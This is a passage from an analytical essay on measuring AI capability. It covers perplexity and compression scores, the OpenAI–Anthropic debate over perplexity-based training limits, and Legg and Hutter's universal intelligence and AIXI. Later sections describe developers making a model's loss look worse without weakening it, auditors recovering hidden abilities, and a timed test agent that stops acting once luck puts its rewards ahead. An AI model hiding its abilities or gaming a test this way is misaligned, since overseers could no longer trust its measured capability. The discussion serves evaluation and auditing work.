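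The largest inequality between the people and the models is how much they have read. Teahan and Cleary cite an estimate that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 and 550 million words. The 125-million-parameter model learned from an 800 GB collection, which at six bytes per word is about 130 billion words. Relevant reading helps a great deal. Teahan and Cleary's compressor needed 2.93 bits per letter for the last chapter of *Emma* with no preparation, but 1.56 after processing the rest of the novel and Austen's other five. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have beaten people because they store more general knowledge. This is a serious objection only if the test is meant to measure the ability to learn rather than present ability.

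Reading speed also provides evidence about human prediction, without guessing games. People slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can check how well a model's probabilities predict reading times. In early studies, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times, but this trend has reversed for larger models. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes the reversal partly to the models' memory, which far exceeds a person's. These results fit the view that models have overtaken people at prediction, although reading times don't give a human score in bits.

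Large models almost certainly predict ordinary web text better than people do, then, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

### How much text a judge needs

A tester can also compare models with people without asking anyone for probabilities. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes the Direct Approach, which measures how much text a judge must read to tell a model's output from human writing. The more text the judge needs, the closer the model is to human performance.

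Log-perplexity limits how quickly any judge can decide. Let L be the model's log-perplexity on human text and H the entropy of that text, both in nats per token. An ideal judge knows how likely the human and the model each are to produce every token. As the judge reads human text, the log odds that a human wrote it rise by L − H per token on average. A judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1 therefore needs about

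T = ln 10 / (L − H)

tokens. Liu estimates the gap for GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 0.14 nats, which gives 16 tokens. Halving the gap doubles the amount of text needed.

Human judges are slower, by a factor that Barnett and Besiroglu assume is constant. Most of their colleagues' guesses at this factor were between 10 and 290. Liu estimated 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then said whether their partner was human. At a factor of 10, a human judge would need about 160 tokens to identify GPT-4.

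The formula also requires the entropy of human text, which nobody can calculate exactly. Liu found that most estimates for English centre on 0.8 bits per character, but a widely used formula for how loss falls with scale implies 0.54. The difference is about 0.8 nats per token, nearly six times the gap that Liu estimated for GPT-4. The calculation also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a long text.

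The approach also assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert must be as competent as the expert. The converse is false, because a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no human would use. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the difficulty of perfect imitation as an upper limit on the difficulty of matching human performance. That limit can be far too high. Liu calculated in 2024 that scaling up a GPT-style model until it could imitate a 4,000-word scientific paper would cost 200 years of world economic output.

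Competent models can still be easy to identify. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by leading models. The detectors missed at most 1% of passages written from a simple prompt, but 10% to 18% of those in which the model imitated a particular author. How easily a model can be identified therefore depends on its instructions as well as its ability.

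### Ahead at prediction, behind at most work

In the 1990s, people still predicted text better than computers did. On the passage that Cover and King used, Teahan and Cleary's compressor needed 1.73 bits per letter, compared with 1.25 for the combined human bets. Kontoyiannis quotes Cover as saying that a computer that compresses text as well as the best human should count as understanding it.

Small models predicted text better than ordinary people, even though people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. The predictor gains from every regularity in spelling, punctuation and names, including many that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Enough of these small gains can let a model outscore a person who follows the argument better.

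If intelligence is defined strictly by compression score, those small models were more intelligent than the people they beat. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must also reject the idea that matching the human score means matching human intelligence. Code length might still rank language models correctly against one another, because they learn in similar ways and their strengths are more alike than those of a model and a person.

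## Checking whether compression predicts ability

To check whether code length ranks language models correctly, a tester scores many models on both compression and tasks, then compares the two sets of scores. If they agree closely, testers could save work by measuring compression instead of running a long series of task tests. Models whose two scores disagree deserve the most attention, because either they have an ability that compression doesn't measure or one of their scores is wrong.

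### Thirty-one models, twelve benchmarks

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this check on 31 publicly available models. They split ability into three areas and had the models compress a different kind of text for each: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematical reasoning. They took task scores from twelve benchmarks. They chose recent text, which the models were unlikely to have trained on, and measured compression in bits per character so that they could compare models that use different tokens.

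In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. It is negative because better models need fewer bits. Squaring this gives 0.90, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 90% of the variation in benchmark scores. The result is more informative because the models came from many developers. Within a single family, the largest model usually does best at everything, so almost any two measures are strongly correlated.

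Huang and colleagues tested base models, which have gone through only pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and laboratories have since put far more work into the training stages after pretraining.

### Why single benchmarks are harder to predict

Averaging scores over several benchmarks hides the quirks of each, much as Boring expected special abilities to cancel out in the total of a test battery. Scores on a single benchmark follow compression less closely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.10 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.12, so it chooses the wrong one. A better model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. It encodes the right answer in one fewer bit but still gets the question wrong, because the wrong answer has also become more probable.

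In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each step in converting a model's probabilities into an accuracy score weakened the correlation with the scale of the model's training. Predicting accuracy also requires predicting how probability shifts among the particular wrong answers to each question, and the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure this.

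Long tasks have a different problem, which is that a small drop in loss can greatly increase the success rate. A model that gets each step of a 200-step proof right with probability 0.99 completes the proof 13% of the time. At 0.995 it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.999, 82%. The average loss per step falls only from 0.010 to 0.001 nats over that range, a change that would hardly show in an average over ordinary text.

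A developer who trains a series of models with the same recipe can still predict accuracy on individual benchmarks fairly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training text to model size, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute. Predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better than the usual method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. So even when accuracy on a benchmark is predictable, loss is not necessarily its best predictor.

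### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for compression as a measure of AI progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure, and he began by publishing OpenAI's figures.

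OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured base models on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

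Log-perplexity is an average of negative natural logarithms, so it converts back into a typical probability for the token that actually came next:

e^(−0.99) = 0.37

e^(−0.91) = 0.40

e^(−0.76) = 0.47

The typical probability rose from 37% to 47% in about four years. A reader would not guess from those percentages alone that the weaker model struggled with school mathematics while the stronger one solved research problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was observed only afterwards, on one company's models.

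Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. This is partly why he likes the measure. A benchmark covers only the abilities somebody thought to test, and stops being useful once models score near 100%. Loss can still fall after that, and a laboratory can measure it before later stages of training begin.

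His proposal is a set of common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a definite milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length, and the quoted text does not give a number for the first limit.

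Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises: laboratories' scores are hard to compare, the scores don't show which dangers to test for, they don't measure progress made outside pretraining, and the lowest possible score is unknown. That minimum is the entropy of the code itself. If it is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Equal drops in the score may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

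### Same loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied on December 4 and published his company's loss curve as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His main evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale.

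The table gives these figures as they appear in a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column comes from the public version of the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to late 2025.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
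| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are about 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3, and their uncertainty ranges on the public index don't overlap. A loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Across these four models, the correlation between loss and Anthropic's index is about zero. Adding one much newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4, changes it to −0.88. Across the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, the correlation is −0.98, even though Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279 and score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. When the models in a sample range from weak to very strong, the correlation will be close to −1 whether or not loss can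 rank models of similar strength. The same caution applies to the −0.95 that Huang and colleagues found.

Reinforcement learning, a training stage that follows pretraining, causes the gaps. The model attempts problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 2 of every 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60. The model could already write the correct solution, so it may have learned few new facts. Its benchmark score rises sharply, but its pretraining loss doesn't change because the laboratory measured it before this stage began.

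Two systems built on the same base model must have the same pretraining loss, however differently they perform. The near-identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that they share roughly the same base model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply it.

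Models such as o1 also write out their reasoning before they answer. This doesn't improve their scores on a prediction test, because they have to give a probability for the next token immediately. According to OpenAI, written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. For example, the test would not measure a model's ability to name the murderer in a detective novel after writing a thousand words of notes.

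Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write what earns a reward, which differs from what people usually write. A finished model can therefore predict ordinary text worse than its base model while doing nearly every task better, so measuring loss again after this stage would not fix the problem.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison, because neither had the long-reasoning training that produced o1 and o3. The one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Compression does seem to predict ability when the later training is similar, and Kaplan doesn't deny this. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes his view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Even the lower bound holds only if the developer does the later training competently.

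Task scores have also started to improve faster without a similar change in loss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

In 2026 the opposite happened. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. The index has no natural unit, so the two measures could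 move at different speeds and still rank models in the same order. But nobody can convert a given drop in loss into a fixed number of index points.

### How much ability grows at a fixed perplexity

The OpenAI comparison uses a handful of models from one company. In November 2026, Ivanov examined the same question in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He included every reasoning model that had both a score on the Epoch index and an available base model, except one that was too big for his machine. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

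Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation of this form:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient of interest, c, measures how much higher a finished model scores than one released a year earlier whose base model predicts text equally well. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about half of the progress (6.9 / 13.3, or 52%) would have happened without any improvement in compression.

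The fit has an R² of 0.90, so perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in index scores. This happens to match the square of the correlation that Huang and colleagues found using compression alone. For reasoning models, the equation must also include the release date.

The coefficient c includes everything that improved over time apart from perplexity. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but developers may also have trained more on problems that resemble the benchmarks, so 6.9 points may overstate the gain in real ability.

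The estimate implies that under a limit on perplexity, progress would continue at about half its former speed. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown such a limit could achieve, and gives a range of 35% to 75% for the remaining speed. He doubts that the figure applies reliably to the leading closed models, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve them. OpenAI's models give some reason for that doubt. From o1 to o3, with almost no change in loss, scores rose in four months by 4.5 points on the public index and 6.5 on Anthropic's, two to three times Ivanov's rate. However, this is only one pair of models, from the period when this kind of training was new.

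### Ways the score misleads, and what to do about them

Measuring loss per token favours models that split text into smaller pieces. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look much closer to a limit set on perplexity per token. Converting the scores to bits per byte removes this problem, and several OpenAI employees replied that the conversion is easy.

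The same error can occur within one company's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new set of tokens the company introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would be due to the change in tokens. The change could not explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1, because both models came after it.

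**Test files.** The reported losses of Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) don't show which model compresses better, because each company used its own code and units. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, which it would have to keep secret and replace regularly. The dataset should also be large, because a small file can make a curve bend by chance. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

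**More code in training.** Ord has also objected that OpenAI tests its models on code and that recent models train on more of it, which would make their scores on code improve faster than their general ability. Anthropic's losses also fall much more steeply in 2026, on a different codebase, so a fluke in OpenAI's small test file is less likely. Ord's objection still stands, because both companies measure on code and may have trained on more of it.

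The remedy is to test on several kinds of text. Ivanov calculated perplexity separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using three datasets for each. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of measure. Individual datasets agreed less consistently, so it is better to average over several. Ivanov tested open-weight models, and a closed laboratory might have changed its training mix more than the developers of those models did.

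**Leaked test data.** Ivanov used only text newer than the training data of every model he tested, so none of them could have memorised it. Private code is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because programmers often copy and adapt code, and a similar file can end up in the training data even if the held-out file does not. A tester should search the training data for long matching passages as well as whole files.

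If benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, its task score rises but its perplexity on fresh text stays the same. On a chart of the two scores, the model then appears to have an ability that compression doesn't measure.

Developers usually want their model's loss to look low, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to make it look high, which is much easier. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test file, but the model could still be extremely capable.

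An auditor would notice an infinite score, but a moderate version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a developer wants a model with a loss of 0.76 to report 0.80. The Z tokens have to supply the whole difference, so each must take

0.04 × 200 = 8 nats

more than it should. The model can do this by giving those tokens about one three-thousandth of their proper probability, since e⁸ is roughly 3,000. At the pace of OpenAI's progress since February 2026, a difference of 0.04 is worth about three months.

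A tester can catch this trick by looking at the losses of individual tokens as well as their average, because the excess loss comes from one small group of tokens. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also read the training code and data, and train the model a little more to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. A model that has only learned to avoid Z should recover quickly.

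Some of the methods Kaplan lists, as reported by 机器之心, look like ordinary engineering. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule, add a second training goal alongside next-token prediction, or let the format of the test data differ more from that of the training data. Each change would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished system.

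Kaplan argues that this would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. A developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it to lower its score on a capabilities index. Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to game than most plausible measures, except by someone who deliberately sabotages it on a particular dataset.

Auditors can deal with deliberate tricks, but they can't settle what counts as a trick. For instance, a company might have good technical reasons to switch to text diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of predicting one token after another. Its next-token loss would then no longer mean what it used to, and testers would have to use task success instead.

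### Base models and finished systems

For base models, the evidence supports using compression to predict average performance across many tasks. If two models differ widely in bits per byte on a large, varied and recent body of text, testers can expect the better compressor to do better on average. They can't reliably use the score to tell which of two similar models is stronger, how either will do on a particular benchmark, or at what loss a new ability will appear.

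Within those limits, loss has an advantage over training computation, the measure regulators mostly use. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that loss now reflects ability far better than computation does, because better algorithms have improved models more than extra computation has in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in Californian and New York law, and some of them were among the most capable models.

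A finished system's compression score measures the base model, before later training. A low loss is good evidence that a laboratory could build a capable system on that base, but o3 showed that a mediocre loss is only weak evidence that it couldn't. Finding out what a finished system can do therefore requires testing it on tasks. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capabilities index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

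None of these correlations includes people. A model with 125 million parameters beat nearly all of Shlegeris's participants at guessing the next token, but it would come near the bottom of any of these task rankings, far below the people it beat. We therefore can't use a line fitted to language models to estimate a person's ability from their bits per letter.

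## Scoring goal achievement over all computable environments

Testers have to give a finished system tasks to find out what it can do, and any list of tasks favours the systems that happen to be good at them. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid making a list. They condensed dozens of earlier definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically. Their measure, universal intelligence, includes every task that a computer program can specify.

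### From a sentence to a formula

A tester can explain a goal to a person, but not to a dog or a simple program. Animal trainers use treats instead. Legg and Hutter use a reward, a number the agent receives with each observation. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs from one environment to the next. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and may switch to another guess.

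Rewards arrive over time, so the measure needs a rule for adding them up. A discount factor γ would do this, but its value can change which of two agents scores higher. With γ = 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed γ, some tasks need a longer planning horizon. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that did not depend on γ.

They solved this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, a game might give a reward of 1/2 for a correct first move, 1/4 for a correct second move, and so on. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ, and is always between 0 and 1. Without the limit, an agent that earned 1 per step forever and an agent that earned 0.1 per step forever would both have an infinite total, so the measure would score them equally.

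The limit doesn't remove the choice between early and late rewards, because each environment now has its own schedule for giving them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that a program usually has to be longer to give much of its reward late. Short programs therefore tend to give most of it in the first few steps, before an agent has had time to learn.

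The measure includes every environment that a program can simulate. Chance may play a part, as long as the program can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give an environment less weight the longer its shortest description is. If K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ in bits, the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

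Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as the correct answer. With the weights 2^(−K), an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average, even if it is sometimes wrong. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, since it might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

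Nobody can compute Υ, but Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents by reasoning about the formula. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the formula. A program that only records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because many environments contain some regularity that it can use. This program does badly in a game that gives a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, none for climbing, and a much larger one for sliding down. A program that plans two steps ahead learns to climb, so it scores higher still.

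### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. It in effect adds planning to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. AIXI starts with every program that could be its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After each step it discards the programs that don't fit what it has observed. It then works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each remaining program, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average reward.

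Suppose three programs remain, one of 2 bits and two of 3 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Under the 2-bit program, the left button pays 1 and the right button pays nothing. Under both 3-bit programs, the right button pays 0.8 and the left button pays nothing. If only the next step matters, the two buttons are worth

left: 1/4 × 1 = 0.25

right: (1/8 + 1/8) × 0.8 = 0.20

and AIXI presses the left button. If no reward comes, it discards the 2-bit program and presses the right button next time.

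No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes it as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. AIXI is also not the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving software would drive better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

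### A one-bit change can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) does too. Suppose two agents perform equally well everywhere except in three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, and agent B earns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The three environments contribute the same amount to both scores:

A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.253

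B: 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.253

The table shows what happens when the tester measures complexity in two other programming languages.

| Complexities (bits) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 0.166 | 0.291 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.241 | 0.203 |

B scores clearly higher than A in one language and lower in the other, although the agents are the same and no complexity differs by more than one bit between the two languages.

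Theorists call the chosen language the reference machine, after the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines adds a fixed overhead, which is negligible when compressing a gigabyte of text. In Υ, however, the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Adding more environments to the test doesn't help, because switching machines changes their weights too.

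In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy almost the highest possible score. They also proved that for any version of AIXI, some machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. A tester who knows AIXI's first action can get this result by choosing a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

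AIXI itself relies on a reference machine to weight the programs it considers, and a bad one can ruin its behaviour. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent ever departs from the policy, its reward in that environment is zero from then on. With 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from trying anything else, so it does nothing whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. It never discovers that its real environment doesn't punish other actions, because it would have to try one to find out. This version of AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value when measured on an ordinary machine.

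Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit by including the choice of weights in the definition of Υ, so that Υ becomes a family of measures. By Bridgman's standard, each measure defines a separate concept.

### Can a better choice of machine solve the problem?

Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would matter little for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their theorems show what a rigged machine can do to the scores, but not how much the scores would differ between two ordinary programming languages. The three-environment example shows, however, that even without rigging, a small change in the weights can reverse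 the ranking of agents with similar totals but different strengths.

It is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest ones by calculating how easily machines can simulate one another, but the probabilities he was looking for don't exist. Another idea is to accept a machine only if a short program can translate between it and some standard machine. The tester must still choose the standard, though, and the rule doesn't exclude the threatening machine. When the threat has 99% of the weight, that machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary machine.

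Some remedies improve AIXI without improving the measure. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine is used. But an agent can meet this guarantee by falling into a trap where every action gives almost no reward, because no other behavior would then do better. BayesExp also has to take some actions despite good evidence that they are dangerous. And however well the agent explores, the tester still needs a reference machine to calculate Υ.

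Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below some level of complexity, which removes the few simple ones that dominate the sum. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that nobody knows where to set the level, and that a tester needs simple environments to measure weak agents.

A tester can also choose a machine deliberately, as Legg and Veness (2011) recommend in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They note that a language built around lists, such as Lisp, would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic. For predicting success in the real world, the best machine would be one whose short programs resemble situations that occur there. Such a machine would be hard to build, and its score would depend on human judgement, but people could at least use evidence to argue about the choice.

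### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness also turned Υ into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of programs. If a tester writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore turn up more often, and the tester can take a plain average of the agent's scores without calculating anyone's Kolmogorov complexity:

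AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) × (sum of π's scores in N sampled programs)

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, which makes BF easy to sample from. At each step, the test program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in one turn, never read the agent's actions, or never produced output.

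One bit in each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so that gains become losses. The testers ran every program both ways so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They gave each run a fixed length instead of discounting rewards, because discounting gives the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has learned the most.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent and an agent called Freq, which mostly repeats whichever action has had the best average reward and ignores its observations. They also tested three versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The most complex agent was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI ranked first, followed by the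 three Q-learning agents, Freq and the random agent.

The researchers expected this order. In shorter runs, though, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model learns slowly. Run length therefore affects the ranking much as a discount factor would. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score, but extending the history it learned from beyond eight steps did not seem to help.

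The ranking stayed broadly the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is some evidence that small changes to the reference machine don't greatly alter the ranking. But these were all variants of one language, and they acknowledged that BF gave them only a single data point. The agents also differed widely in sophistication. To compare two similar agents, a tester would need to repeat the test with quite different languages, and should run both agents on the same sampled programs so that neither gets an easier set.

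### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for anything from an insect-like program to a person or a far more capable machine, and that a tester could stop at any time. They thought sampling environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights would make a poor test. By their estimate, about 16 environments with complexities of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly. Many simple environments would also be useless for testing, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

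They therefore restricted the environments in two ways. First, rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. Second, at every point the agent's choices must still be able to affect its rewards within a set number of steps. This second restriction still allows an agent to make a mistake that it can never undo.

The second restriction rules out the environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs, where one action leaves an agent with zero reward forever, but it allows similar ones. An environment could give a reward of about −1 at every step after one first move and about +1 after the other. A random agent would still average zero, and later actions would still change the rewards slightly. Scores also still depend on the reference machine, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list among the settings of their test.

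To make complexity computable, they add the logarithm of a program's slowest response time to its length. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 computing steps has a complexity of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. This also discourages using short programs that would keep the agent waiting for hours.

The test starts with very simple environments and very little time in each. It becomes harder after the agent succeeds and easier after it fails, and the agent gets more time as the test goes on. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how capable or fast the agent is.

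A timed agent can cheat by acting quickly and at random until its average reward happens to be positive, and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe address this by counting fewer of the agent's actions the longer it stays idle. The latest actions are dropped first, and with them the lucky rewards that made the agent stop. If it takes ten actions in two seconds and then does nothing until the tenth second, only the first 2/10 of its actions (two) count.

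### People against a simple learning program

Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score on their measure, but they suggested that humans might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried to find out by giving the same tests to a Q-learning program and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

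In each exercise, the player moved between connected squares on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards on the squares they visited. Neutral symbols stood for the characters, so players had to work out which was which. Each person did seven exercises, each with three to nine squares and 20 to 80 moves. The program took the same tests through an interface suited to a machine.

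The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and the program 0.259. Random play would average zero. The difference between the people and the program wasn't statistically significant. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the people could have been slightly better than the program or somewhat worse. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex.

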